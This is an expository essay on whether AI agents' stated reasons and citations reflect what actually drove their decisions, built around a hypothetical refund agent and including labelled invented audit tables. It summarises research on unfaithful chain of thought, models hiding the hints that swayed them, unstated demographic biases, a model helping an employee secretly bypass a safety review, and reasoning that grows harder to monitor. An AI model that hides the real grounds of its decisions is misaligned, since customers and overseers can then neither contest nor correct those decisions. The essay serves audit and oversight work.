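*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) draws this distinction for retrieval systems, the kind that Nevada bought to draft its benefit rulings. Earlier evaluations had mostly tested whether the cited document supported the statement. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the document was among those retrieved, supports the statement, and had a causal effect on it. By their definition, every faithful citation is also correct. For policy decisions, it is more useful to assess correctness and faithfulness separately, as Brandes does with merits and fidelity.

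Their example is a model asked for the capital of Germany. It may cite a passage that names Berlin because it took the answer from there, or because it already knew the answer and found a passage that agreed, and the output would be the same either way. It may also cite a passage about Berlin's nightlife just because the word "Berlin" appears in it. A refund agent could similarly cite clause 4.6 without relying on it. Many shops refuse to take back final-sale items, so the model may have learned to expect that rule before reading the clause.

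Some systems write the answer first and then search for supporting documents, which makes their citations unfaithful by design. A model that cites as it writes may be faithful, but is not guaranteed to be. In an experiment by Wallat and colleagues, up to 57% of citations appeared to be post-hoc rationalizations.

### Moving a citation with four words

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated that experiment with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and added a control that the original lacked. Their planting test works as follows:

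1. The model answers a question from five numbered passages, ending each sentence with exactly one citation.
2. The researchers copy four consecutive words from one of those sentences and add them to the end of a passage that the answer didn't cite.
3. They run the model again with the same prompt. The passage it originally cited is still there, unchanged.
4. They find the sentence in the new answer that best matches the original one and check whether it now cites the altered passage.

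In one case the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited that summary instead.

The table shows how often the citation moved on four sets of factual questions. The right-hand column covers three search agents that developers built from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct final answers.

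| Question set | Original model | Three agents trained on correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| NQ | 14.0% | 12.8% to 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 7.5% to 13.4% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.6% to 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 3.6% to 5.9% |

The extra training did not make citations more faithful. The study would probably have detected a change of about seven percentage points but could have missed a smaller one. The only statistically clear difference was that one agent did three points worse than the original model on RAGTruth. Khan and Bhuyan point out that the reward ignored citations, so citing the wrong passage did not lower it. A refund agent trained only on whether it reached the right outcome would likewise receive no penalty for citing the wrong clause.

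Khan and Bhuyan needed a control because any edit to a passage might change the citations, so they subtracted the rate at which the model cited the passage without the planted words. In the main version of the test this rate is zero, because deleting the words restores the original input. In another version they planted the words in a passage that the answer already cited for a different sentence, and counted any citation of it. The model cited these passages in 79% to 90% of runs with the planted words and in every run without them. The rates were high because the researchers had chosen passages that the answer already cited.

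A moved citation shows that the model chooses citations partly by matching words, but not where the answer came from. The model could have taken Ledger's name from the right article both times and then cited the wrong number. Khan and Bhuyan also concede that the altered passage contains the words of the claim, so citing it could count as following the instruction to answer from the passages. They did not check by hand how often that interpretation fits. A citation that doesn't move is also weak evidence of the answer's source, because a model answering from memory could still cite the best-matching passage every time.

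These results apply to policy clauses only by analogy. The models were small, and a model can often answer a factual question from memory, but it can't have memorised a customer's delivery date. The planting test would also be harder to interpret with a policy, because adding "sold as final sale" to a clause about gift wrapping may change what the clause means, and the agent might then be right to cite it.

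### Reasons that leave out the cause

Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer (called chain of thought). If the decision depends on that text, a clause the reasoning relies on probably influenced the decision. Researchers have tested this assumption mainly by planting hints in prompts.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Language models don't always say what they think*, gave models multiple-choice questions with a cue added to the prompt, such as a suggested answer. If removing the cue changes the answer, the cue mattered and faithful reasoning should mention it. The models often argued convincingly for the answer the cue favored without mentioning the cue. Chen and colleagues repeated the test in 2025 with reasoning models, which are trained to write out long reasoning before they reply. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that in those tests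 Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 often failed to mention the hints that had influenced them, acknowledging them as little as 25% of the time.

Reasoning models produce a thinking text and an answer, and the thinking often discloses more. In *Lie to Me* (2026), GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93.0% of its thinking texts and in none of its answers. Those figures are approximate because they come from keyword matching. Scoring is a general problem in this work, and two methods of judging faithfulness in the same study gave overall rates of 69.7% and 82.6%. But scoring alone is unlikely to explain a gap as wide as 93 to 0. A customer receives only the answer, so the shop's log may mention the 41 days while her notice mentions only the final-sale label. That is a good reason to keep the thinking text with the decision record, even though the thinking can leave things out too.

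Planted hints are artificial, and a model might treat them as something it isn't supposed to discuss. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning with ordinary, naturally worded questions too. Thinking models reasoned unfaithfully less often than others, but they still did it sometimes.

In *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), two experts judged individual pieces of reasoning from four models. Of 790 correct answers, 185 (23%) came with reasoning the experts considered unfaithful. Nobody can observe a model's internal reasoning directly, so the experts looked for outward signs of unfaithfulness. The most common sign was a skipped step, which may reflect brevity rather than a hidden cause. Some of the 185 cases are therefore probably closer to the incomplete justifications in RGDT-Bench than to rationalization.

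All this work concerns general knowledge, mathematics or logic, and the cue usually shouldn't affect the answer. Similar hidden factors also appear in simulated loan and hiring decisions. The problem with the two refund agents is narrower because both grounds come from the policy, and the notice names the wrong one.

### Answers fixed before the reasoning starts

A model that rationalizes a decision has already made it, and researchers can sometimes find that decision inside the model. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, studied five models with between 1.5 and 9 billion parameters. The models answered yes-or-no questions about whether a historical statement contained an anachronism, whether some behaviour was socially acceptable, whether a sentence about sport was plausible, and whether a conclusion followed from its premises.

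The researchers recorded each model's internal activity just before it began to reason. From 500 training examples per task, they calculated the average difference in activity between cases that would end in "yes" and those that would end in "no", and used it to predict the model's answers to new questions. On the AUROC scale, where guessing scores 50%, the predictions scored at least 98.8% for anachronisms and social behaviour in every model, but only 69% to 88% for logical deduction.

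Cox and colleagues then pushed the model's internal activity towards the opposite answer while it was writing. This often changed the answer, far more often than an equally strong push in an unrelated direction did. The written reasoning changed to fit. One model, pushed towards calling a sentence plausible, wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In other cases the model stated true premises and drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them. A refund record that lists the fault report and clause 4.3, then refuses under 4.2 anyway, has the same pattern, though a mistake could also produce it.

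What a model writes can affect its decision even when it had a likely answer at the start. When the researchers replaced a model's reasoning with a flawed argument for the opposite answer, every model changed more than half of its answers on anachronisms, even though the models hardly needed any reasoning for that task. In a separate test on a reasoning model, altering the model's internal activity rarely changed its answer.

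### When a model has to write things down

Defenders of written reasoning reasonably reply to these findings that if a task is too hard for a model to do without writing out its steps, the answer must depend partly on those steps, and a monitor who reads them will see at least part of what led to it. Cox and colleagues' results fit this. Gemma 2 9B got 65.4% of the logical deductions right without written reasoning and 89.6% with it, and the early predictions were weakest on this task. On anachronisms, written reasoning raised its accuracy only from 87.4% to 87.8%.

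The reply covers fewer tasks as models improve. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests new models before their release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected.

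One of those properties is the need to write things down. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without written working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for the best earlier model. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a similar range for a broader set of tasks, probably 15 to 40 minutes, but the estimate is rough because the model did so well on them. In its documentation for the model, quoted by The Stack, OpenAI acknowledges a "substantial decrease" in how well the model's reasoning can be monitored.

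Matching one clause to simple facts is much easier than that. To decide the refund, an employee would compare 41 with 30, look for a fault report and read a label, which would take perhaps a minute. Even the earlier models could probably do this without writing out any reasoning, so the difficulty of such a decision is no assurance that the written reasoning affected it.

Other decisions under rules are harder. A Nevada benefits ruling can take a referee several hours, and the models in RGDT-Bench gave less complete justifications when they had to find the relevant clauses in longer documents. The reply may still hold for these decisions, but much of the work is reading, and a figure based on mathematics problems doesn't measure how much a model can read without taking notes.

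An agent that can decide without written reasoning doesn't necessarily ignore the reasoning it writes. A refund agent that writes out each condition may well use what it has written, as the models did when they adopted flawed arguments about anachronisms. Finding out whether it does requires an experiment on the agent.

### Changing the instructions and running the model again

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs such experiments automatically. It gives a model tens of thousands of prompts, collects 30 responses to each and looks for surprising behaviour. A second model, the investigator, then proposes causes and tests them by editing the prompt, usually in 5 to 15 ways, and measuring how often the behaviour recurs. For example, in 26 of 30 responses, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed what a short piece of code did. When the investigator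 renamed two misleading parameters, "max" and "min", to "a" and "b", the error rate fell to 1 in 30.

In two of the published cases, a written instruction caused the model's behaviour. One model invented a file name for a tool call because a rule told it to reply with "NO other text". Without the rule, it pointed out that the file was missing. Another model helped an employee secretly bypass a safety review, and this depended on a line telling it to be "direct, honest, and bold". Neither instruction appeared to call for what the model did, so a reader might never have connected the two without seeing how the behaviour changed when the instruction was deleted.

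Karvonen and colleagues also tried to do without experiments. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 three tools for reading a model's internal activity, but none helped it predict which edits would change the model's behaviour. Training a model to predict the effects of edits on its own behaviour worked better. But a different model given the same training predicted those effects just as well, so the trained model seemed to have no special insight into itself. Asking a refund agent whether it would have refused without clause 4.6 is therefore a poor substitute for removing the clause. A full investigation cost about $1 to $2, which is too much for every refund but cheap enough for a regular sample.

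### Editing the policy itself

A few studies have changed the text of a policy and measured the effect on decisions. These studies bear more directly on whether a model used the clause it cites than any work on hints or encyclopaedia questions does.

*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) tested models that read a record of an agent's actions and a written policy, then rule the actions safe or unsafe. Replacing a strict policy with a lenient one covering the same risks changed between 32% and 71% of the verdicts, almost all in the expected direction, so the verdicts clearly depended on the policy.

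The judges' verdicts also depended on the policy's wording. Rewrites that three annotators certified as preserving the policy's meaning changed up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond the variation from rerunning the same prompt. For three of the four main judges, the most disruptive rewrite moved the exceptions out of the individual rules and into a separate section at the front. A shop that moved clause 4.3 to a list of exceptions could see similar changes. A larger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, changed its verdicts no more than it did on reruns, although 31% of its changes under an equivalent policy were still in clear cases.

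Weng and colleagues altered the whole policy, so their results don't show whether a verdict depended on any one rule. In *Jev-Guard*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) edited single rules, for instance by cutting the time an organisation may keep data from 90 days to 30. They tested a small classifier with separate outputs for whether an agent's proposed action complies with the policy and whether it is safe. The edit should have changed the decision in 30 cases and made no difference in another 30.

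The compliance output was right both before and after the edit to the rules in only 21 of the 30 cases where the answer should have changed, but it was right in all 30 where the answer should have stayed the same. The safety output changed with every edit that mattered, but it kept marking six actions as unsafe for keeping data for 14 days, which the rules allowed. The system gives no written reasons. If it had to cite a clause for those six actions, the obvious choice would be the retention rule, but that citation would be neither correct nor faithful, because the system was enforcing a limit that wasn't in the rules.

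Deleting a sentence can also have little effect on what an agent does. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) looked at summaries that one agent writes for the agent taking over its task. Some contained restrictions that nothing in the record supported. With the original summary, the second agent asked for confirmation before acting in 126 of 148 runs. It asked in 119 runs when a neutral sentence replaced the restriction, and in 114 when the restriction was deleted. These differences could be due to chance. An agent that cited the restriction as its reason for asking would often have been rationalizing, because it usually asked even without the restriction. In a separate check, the researchers planted a false approval in the summary. Neutralizing that sentence reduced the number of runs in which the agent took the action it invited from 53 of 142 to one.

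The same policy text can also affect models differently. In *Toward Agentic Governance* (2026), a study of agents that moderate online forums, one policy led Llama 3.1 8B to intervene every time. The researchers had fitted that policy to data from Claude models, which may explain this. They recommend that audit records specify the exact model version and policy text. An organization that changes either would need to repeat its tests.

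### A clause-removal test for the refund agent

None of these studies removed a clause that an agent had cited and checked whether the decision changed, though doing so would be simple enough. The table shows what three hypothetical agents that had all sent the same notice citing clause 4.6 would do with the day-41 request.

| Version of the policy | Agent that relied on 4.6 | Agent that relied on the 41 days | Agent that refuses everyone |
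|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| Without 4.6 | Refunds | Refuses | Refuses |
| With 4.6, but a 60-day limit | Refuses | Refunds | Refuses |

Removing clause 4.6 distinguishes the agent that relied on it from the other two, and extending the time limit distinguishes those two from each other. An agent that rejects final-sale returns because most shops do would refuse in all three rows. To tell it apart from an agent that refuses everyone, the shop would also have to remove the final-sale label from the order.

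Each version needs many runs, because a model can decide the same case differently from one run to the next. The shop should also try edits that should make no difference, such as rewording 4.6 or deleting a clause about gift wrapping. If those change the outcome as often as removing 4.6 does, the agent is reacting to the change in the text, not to the rule. When the shop removes 4.6, it also has to remove it from everything the agent draws on. Some developers train a policy into the model so that it need not appear in the prompt, and deleting 4.6 from the prompt would not remove it from such a model. *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents* (2025) examines this approach and proposes overriding part of a learned policy with new text and measuring whether the model still completes its tasks correctly.

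The test can give a wrong result when two clauses lead to the same decision. If the customer had never reported a fault, both the time limit and the final-sale rule would exclude her. An agent that relied entirely on 4.6 would still refuse without it, because 4.2 also excludes her, and the test would wrongly suggest that the agent had not used 4.6. Lifting both restrictions would show only that the refusal depended on at least one of them.

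Even a clear result shows only how the agent tends to behave. If it refuses in 29 of 30 runs with clause 4.6 and in one of 30 without it, the shop can tell the customer that its agent normally refuses such requests because of the final-sale rule. The shop can't be certain that the rule caused the refusal she received.

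## Can an unstated factor decide the case behind a valid clause?

An agent can pass the clause-removal test and still treat cases with the same relevant facts differently. If the shop deleted clause 4.8, the agent would have no ground for any goodwill refund, so the clause helps to cause each one. But it doesn't determine which customers get a refund. Suppose two customers each bought a final-sale item and reported a fault on day 12. The agent can tell one that refusal would be unreasonable because she reported the fault on day 12, and tell the other that refusal is reasonable because his item was final-sale. Both notices cite the right clause and true evidence. If she wrote a polished message and he wrote a careless one, the quality of the writing may have decided who got the refund, and neither notice would mention it. This can happen even if the shop has no hidden motive of the kind the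 Secretary of Commerce seemed to have in the census case.

Agents differ widely in how they use this kind of discretion. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?*, Ng, Hong and colleagues (2026) had seven models handle simulated complaints and recorded the goodwill payments each model offered. In retail complaints, Qwen3-32B's average offer was nearly four times that of Llama 3.3 70B. Agents often offered money before they had found out enough about what went wrong.

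### Factors that models leave out

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, built an automated search for factors that affect decisions but seldom appear in the reasoning. They tried it on seven models making three kinds of decision: whether to interview a job applicant, approve a loan or admit a student. The search works as follows:

1. A language model reads 30 sample applications for each task and proposes factors that might sway a decision, such as gender or tone. It does not see any decisions.
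2. Another model writes two versions of each application that differ in one factor, and a separate check discards factors whose edits change too much else.
3. The model under test decides both versions and writes out its reasoning.
4. The search reports a factor if it shifts decisions in one direction more than chance would explain, and if the model cites it in at most 30% of the responses where the decision flipped.

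Calling a factor irrelevant counts as citing it, but only repeating an applicant's details does not. The researchers used 1,336 résumés, 2,500 synthetic loan applications and 1,500 synthetic student applications.

In the loan task, one sentence about the applicant's religion changed some of Claude Sonnet 4's decisions. The model approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped. In one pair with identical finances, the model treated the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern in one version and decided in the other that his creditworthiness outweighed it. A lender could have stated that ratio correctly in both notices.

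Another pair of applications described a janitor who reported an income of $156,564. When the application identified him as Caucasian, the same model called the income suspiciously high for a janitor and raised the possibility of fraud. It called the income strong and approved the loan when the application identified him as African American. Ethnicity shifted approvals by 6.0 points in that test, and the model cited it in 1.7% of the responses where the decision flipped.

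The search reported 52 effects of this kind, ranging from 1.5 to 6.0 points and averaging 3.4. Some came from testing the same factor in different ways, such as by changing a name or a pronoun, so there were fewer than 52 separate factors. Every gender effect favoured women, and every effect of race, ethnicity or religion favoured the minority group. Six effects concerned language or tone. One model preferred job applicants who spoke Spanish, three approved more loans when the application was in good English, and two approved more when its tone was formal. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that safety training may have overcorrected for prejudice against women and minorities, but they have no direct evidence for this.

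They also describe the effects as smaller than those in studies of human employers, citing a 2004 experiment in which résumés with white-sounding names drew 50% more calls from employers than those with Black-sounding names. But 50% was the relative difference between call rates of about 9.7% and 6.5%. The absolute gap was about three percentage points, close to the average effect in the models, though in the opposite direction.

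The models cited most of the factors that the search proposed. Of the factors it didn't report for six of the seven models, the search dropped 83% because the model cited them too often and 17% because they had no statistically significant effect. Many of the cited factors may also have had no effect, since the search dropped them before measuring their effects.

Whether a model cites a factor also depends on the task. Good English affected loan decisions without appearing in the reasoning. In hiring it had a much larger effect, 21.5 points in one test, but the model cited it in 79% of its responses. Grok 4.1 Fast was the most open about demographic factors. It mentioned one race-related factor in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. A model can call a factor irrelevant and still be swayed by it, so this openness doesn't show that Grok was fairer.

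To test the search, the researchers secretly instructed a model to favour certain applicants and hide the reason. The search found 34 of the 40 planted preferences. It missed the other six because it wrongly classified the factor as one the model had cited, so it probably missed some real effects in the main study too.

### A fair result in a simple test

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) had earlier tested four instructions against race and gender discrimination in hiring decisions. In a simple test with these instructions, race and gender made almost no difference to who got an interview. When the researchers added realistic details, such as the employer's name and location and a description of its culture from its careers page, gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared, again in favour of Black and female candidates.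 For example, Mistral Small 24B's racial gap rose from 2 points to 11.

Small changes to the prompt had unpredictable effects. Three commercial models showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only "yes" or "no". Asking for reasoning first removed the gaps, but they returned when the prompt also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. An instruction to keep goodwill refunds rare might have a similar effect on a refund agent, so the shop should test its agent with the full prompt and policy it uses for real customers.

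Karvonen and Marks found that the models' written reasoning never mentioned race or gender. This was also true for the 63 résumés they examined most closely, on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when only the demographic signal changed.

### Auditing the goodwill clause

The shop could run a paired-case test on clause 4.8. Suppose it uses its decision records to find 1,000 past requests from customers who had no right to a refund, so that only 4.8 could help them. It writes two versions of each customer's message, one formal and one casual, with the same item, dates, fault and request. The agent then decides all 2,000 versions, with these invented results:

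| | Casual version: refund | Casual version: refusal |
|---|---|---|
| **Formal version: refund** | 282 pairs | 42 pairs |
| **Formal version: refusal** | 18 pairs | 658 pairs |

The agent granted refunds for 324 formal messages and 300 casual ones, a gap of 2.4 percentage points. Every notice cites clause 4.8. Notices granting a refund state that refusal would be unreasonable, and notices refusing one state that it would not be. Each notice supports its conclusion with true facts about the order.

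McNemar's test, which Arcuschin and colleagues also used, shows whether chance could easily produce such a gap. It ignores the 940 pairs in which both versions got the same answer, because they provide no evidence that style mattered. If style made no difference, each of the remaining 60 pairs would be as likely to favour the formal version as the casual one, like 60 tosses of a coin. The test measures how far the actual split is from 30–30:

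(42 − 18)² ÷ (42 + 18) = 576 ÷ 60 = 9.6

If style made no difference, about two audits in a thousand would give a split at least this uneven (*p* ≈ 0.002). Allowing for sampling error, the true gap is probably between about 0.9 and 3.9 points.

Pairing makes the test much more sensitive. If the shop had sent 1,000 formal messages and 1,000 casual ones about unrelated orders, refund rates of 32.4% and 30.0% would have given a *p* of about 0.25, which is no evidence of a difference. Most of the variation between customers comes from their orders, and comparing two versions of the same order removes that variation.

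*Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) is the closest real study to this audit. Priest took 1,000 complaints about American financial companies and had two models rewrite each one in 36 styles, varying the apparent age, education, social status and location of the writer. Three AI systems then decided whether the customer should get money, some other remedy or nothing. Complaints written in older, college-educated and higher-status styles did slightly better, but no gap in the rate of monetary awards exceeded half a percentage point. Yet when he compared two styles of the same complaint, the decision on whether to award money differed in 2.6% to 6.3% of pairs, depending on the system.

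A gap means that one group does better on average, while flips mean that an individual's result depends on how she worded her message. Flips in opposite directions cancel out in the gap. In the invented audit, 6% of pairs flipped, which is near the top of Priest's range, but the 2.4-point gap is about five times the largest gap Priest reports. A real refund agent might therefore show little bias for or against any group and still decide many borderline cases almost arbitrarily. The shop should report both the gap and the flip rate.

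Some studies report only how often judgments flip. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar, 2026) tested 18 models that grade customer-service staff from call transcripts. The study varied factors such as the employee's name, politeness and formality, and between 5.4% and 13.0% of the yes-or-no judgments flipped, depending on the model. This flip rate counts changes in both directions, so it does not separate bias from instability.

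Two more checks would help the shop interpret its result. It should run the same message more than once, as in the clause-removal test. In Priest's study, GPT-4o-mini chose a different outcome for 2.8% of complaints when it was given identical text again. The shop should also change a fact that ought to matter, such as whether the customer reported a fault at all. If that makes no difference either, a small gap for style may only mean that the message has little effect on the agent's decisions. Priest's three systems responded at least 49 times as strongly to relevant facts as to style.

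### Why no single record could reveal the gap

A decision record contains the message the customer sent, and nobody knows what the agent would have done with a different one. A reviewer of the record will find a clause that applies, evidence that is true and an outcome the policy allows. The record could pass on conformance, adequacy and merits.

Even seeing both versions of one case would not show that style decided it, because the agent may have been inconsistent. Of the pairs where the decision changed, 42 favoured the formal version and 18 favoured the other. If inconsistency produced about as many flips in each direction, it would account for about 18 of the 42 and leave about 24 for style, but there would be no way to identify those 24 pairs.

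Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) encountered the same limit in *Value Leakage*, which studies how models' own preferences affect their answers. They measured bias by comparing many answers under different conditions, and they acknowledge that this cannot show whether any particular answer was biased. In one test, a user with an interesting job had a better-paid but duller offer and asked for relevant research. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 cited a study on how employees can make their jobs more meaningful in 50% of its answers when the offer came from Anthropic, and in 15% when the user was thinking of leaving Anthropic. It also presented the study as a stronger reason to move in the first case. The study is real and relevant, so a user who saw only one answer would have no reason to object to the citation.

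Individual records are still useful for an audit. If each one names its clause, the shop can find all the cases decided under clause 4.8, where an unstated factor could most easily affect the outcome. But it can't just compare real customers who write formally with those who write casually, because the two groups may also buy different items or report faults at different times. It has to create pairs of cases that differ only in writing style.

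### What a paired-case test can miss

A paired-case test covers only the factors someone thought to vary. The shop might test formality and never consider the length of the message, the time of day or a mention of a large social media following. An automated search helps, but its results varied when Arcuschin and colleagues repeated the loan search five times on one model. The search found a gender effect every time, effects of good English and formal tone four times, and an effect of minority ethnicity only twice. No run contradicted another, but a single run would have given an incomplete list.

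Results from one task may not apply to another either. Formal tone affected loan decisions in two models, but the researchers found no significant effect when they tested it in hiring on one model. The shop can't assume a factor won't affect refund decisions just because it had no significant effect on another task.

Edits can also change more than the factor being tested. In the casual version of one loan pair about tone, a man wanted $73,937 for a vacation to "relax and have some great times". In the formal version, he wanted his family to recharge and create lasting memories. The model rejected the casual version and approved the formal one, but the mention of family may have mattered as much as the tone. Other edits produced unlikely people, such as a Hindu applicant called Miguel Garcia. The quality check had already removed 42% of the proposed factors, mostly before any model was tested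 on them.

Priest had two models look for altered facts in a sample of his rewrites. One flagged 3.3% of them for a change that could affect the remedy, the other flagged 11.7%, and they rarely flagged the same ones. When he excluded every rewrite that either model had flagged, GPT-4o-mini's decisions still differed almost as often, so altered facts probably did not cause most of the flips. The shop should have a person compare a sample of its own pairs, starting with those that flipped.

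Small audits miss moderate effects. With 100 pairs, the shop might see four flips one way and two the other. The same formula then gives (4 − 2)² ÷ 6 = 0.67, with a *p* of about 0.41, even if the true gap is 2.4 points. Arcuschin and colleagues calculated the smallest gap that a test would detect four times out of five if 20% of pairs flipped:

| Number of pairs | Testing one factor (threshold 0.05) | Testing about 50 factors (threshold 0.001) |
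|---|---|---|
| 200 | 8.9 points | 13.1 points |
| 400 | 6.3 points | 9.2 points |
| 800 | 4.4 points | 6.5 points |
| 1,600 | 3.1 points | 4.6 points |

The test is more sensitive when fewer pairs flip for unrelated reasons. At the shop's rate of 6%, 1,000 pairs would usually be enough to detect a gap of about 2.2 points for one factor.

The right-hand column uses a stricter threshold because testing many factors produces false alarms. If the shop tested 50 factors that had no effect, it should expect two or three to fall below 0.05 by chance. A common correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.001. The result for writing style, at 0.002, would then no longer be significant. The shop should decide in advance which few factors worry it most, and use a new set of cases to confirm anything it finds in a wider search.

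A significant result doesn't prove that the agent acted unfairly. Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic shift, whether or not the factor is proper. For example, an agent might favour long-standing customers, and the shop might approve of that. The notice should then give this as a reason, so that customers can object if the shop has recorded their history wrongly.

### Keeping the factor away from the agent

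If the shop decides that writing style should not matter, telling the agent to ignore it may not work, as the anti-discrimination instructions in hiring showed. Priest had a model rewrite every complaint in one plain style before the decision. This cut GPT-4o-mini's gaps for education and social status by about 90%, but reversed two of the gaps in another system. Rewriting the complaints did not make individual decisions clearly more stable, because each rewrite introduced new wording that the system could react to.

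Withholding the irrelevant information is more direct. Betley and colleagues asked coding agents to choose the best answers from a file that labelled each answer with the model that had supposedly written it. The same model had written them all, but the labels influenced the choices. Telling the agents to load only what a fair assessment needed removed the influence in one of the two agents, and telling them to load only the questions and answers removed it in both. The shop could similarly give its agent the order details, dates and fault report without the customer's message.

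However, the message may mention something that should affect the decision, such as an illness or money trouble. Either could make refusal unreasonable under 4.8, but the order database has no field for them. The tone may matter too, since distress can be a sign that a customer is vulnerable, and some regulators expect firms to notice this. Priest therefore recommends keeping the original complaint in the case record and showing it to any human reviewer.

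## How can software make the clause constrain the decision?

In many agent systems, the policy is only text in the prompt, and the tool that cancels a booking or pays a refund will carry out any correctly formatted request, whether or not the policy allows it. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, measured the effect on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers and a program checks the final state of the database. In 78% of the airline tasks that GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, failed, the database was wrong but no tool had reported an error, so the transcript looked like a success.

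Enforced binding closes this gap, and a shop could set it up in five steps:

1. Before anyone looks at a case, the shop turns each clause into conditions that software can test, and fixes the version.
2. The software records the facts of the case, taking them only from sources the shop trusts, such as the carrier's delivery record. A fact that nobody has checked stays "unknown".
3. The software blocks any decision that the recorded facts don't justify under those conditions.
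4. It tells the agent which unchecked facts could still justify a decision.
5. Once a decision passes, the software writes the notice from the record, so the notice can't contain a reason that the record lacks.

### The day-41 request

The day-41 customer reported a fault in time but had bought a final-sale item. Clauses 4.2, 4.3 and 4.6 give four ways to decide whether she has a right to a refund.

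| Decision | Clauses | Facts that justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse as too late | 4.2, 4.3 | More than 30 days since delivery, and no fault reported within 30 days |
| Refuse as a final sale | 4.6 | The order record marks the item as a final sale |
| Refund as in time | 4.2, 4.6 | No more than 30 days since delivery, and not a final sale |
| Refund after a fault report | 4.3, 4.6 | Fault reported within 30 days, and not a final sale |

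Because clause 4.3 is an exception to clause 4.2, the conditions for refusing a late request have to include it. If a shop encoded only 4.2, its software would allow the wrong refusal.

Suppose the agent reads the delivery date, counts 41 days and tries to refuse under 4.2. The software blocks the refusal and reports that nobody has looked for a fault report. The agent searches the support system and finds one from day 12, so it can't refuse under 4.2. It still doesn't know whether the item was labelled final sale, so the software directs it to the order record, which has the label, and then accepts a refusal under 4.6. The notice cites 4.6 and the order record, and adds that the fault report had lifted the time limit.

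The shop can trust the customer's own fault report for this purpose because clause 4.3 requires only that she reported a fault in time, and a dated support ticket proves that. A clause that required the item to be faulty would need other evidence.

If the shop deleted clause 4.6, no line of the table would justify refusing her, so the software would block any refusal the model proposed. The clause therefore constrains the decision even if the model proposed refusing her because 41 days seemed too long.

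The procedure doesn't guarantee a complete justification. An agent that checks the label first could refuse under 4.6 without checking the time limit. If the shop wants every notice to settle both points, it has to require all three facts before it accepts any decision. For clause 4.8, the software can check that somebody recorded a decision about goodwill, but not whether refusal would be unreasonable.

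### PRIME and its error bound

*PRIME* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) describes a system that follows these steps when an agent checks records against written requirements. In the paper's example, a company accepts a report of a software vulnerability if it has a description and either a severity rating and a curator-reviewed advisory, or a link to a published advisory. An agent that finds no curator's review might accept the report anyway, or settle for a weaker conclusion, such as "the report has a description", without trying the link.

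PRIME calls each sufficient combination of conditions an evidence route. It fixes all the routes before any check can run and stores their hash, a short fingerprint computed from the text that changes if anyone edits it. A failed check therefore can't lead the model to rewrite the requirements. A program separate from the agent then runs the checks and marks each condition in a ledger as true, false or unknown. The authorization rule is simple:

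a conclusion is authorized if the ledger establishes every condition on at least one route to it, or to a stronger conclusion

The agent can ask to report whatever it likes, but the program releases only authorized conclusions and words them with fixed templates. This limits how things can go wrong:

P(user sees an unjustified conclusion) ≤ P(the rules are wrong) + P(a recorded fact is wrong)

The full inequality has two more terms, one for the program releasing an unauthorized conclusion and one for a template overstating an authorized one. Khosravi and Huo prove that both are zero if the program and templates work as specified. The remaining sources of error are wrong rules and wrong facts, which a shop can test separately. The policy owner can review the rules, and an auditor can compare recorded facts with their sources, without either having to work out the model's reasoning.

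Khosravi and Huo tested PRIME on 480 tasks built from public records of software vulnerabilities, clinical trials, drug recalls and company filings. The main model was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from 2024. Each task had three possible conclusions of increasing strength, worth about 33, 67 and 100 points if the source records supported them and zero otherwise.

| Set-up | Tasks with an unjustified conclusion | Average score |
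|---|---|---|
| Agent with tools only | 13.0% | 17.9 |
| Agent shown the requirements, routes and ledger | 26.7% | 38.0 |
| PRIME, blocking only | 0% | 30.1 |
| PRIME, blocking and guidance | 0% | 45.5 |
| PRIME, with automatic completion of checks | 0% | 59.2 |

Showing the agent more information doubled the rate of unjustified conclusions, probably because it became much more likely to reach any conclusion. In 67 tasks it reported something that its own ledger ruled out. Two other models, gpt-oss-20b and Mistral-Small-24B, reported unjustified conclusions in 17.7% and 19.4% of tasks when given the same information, and in none under PRIME.

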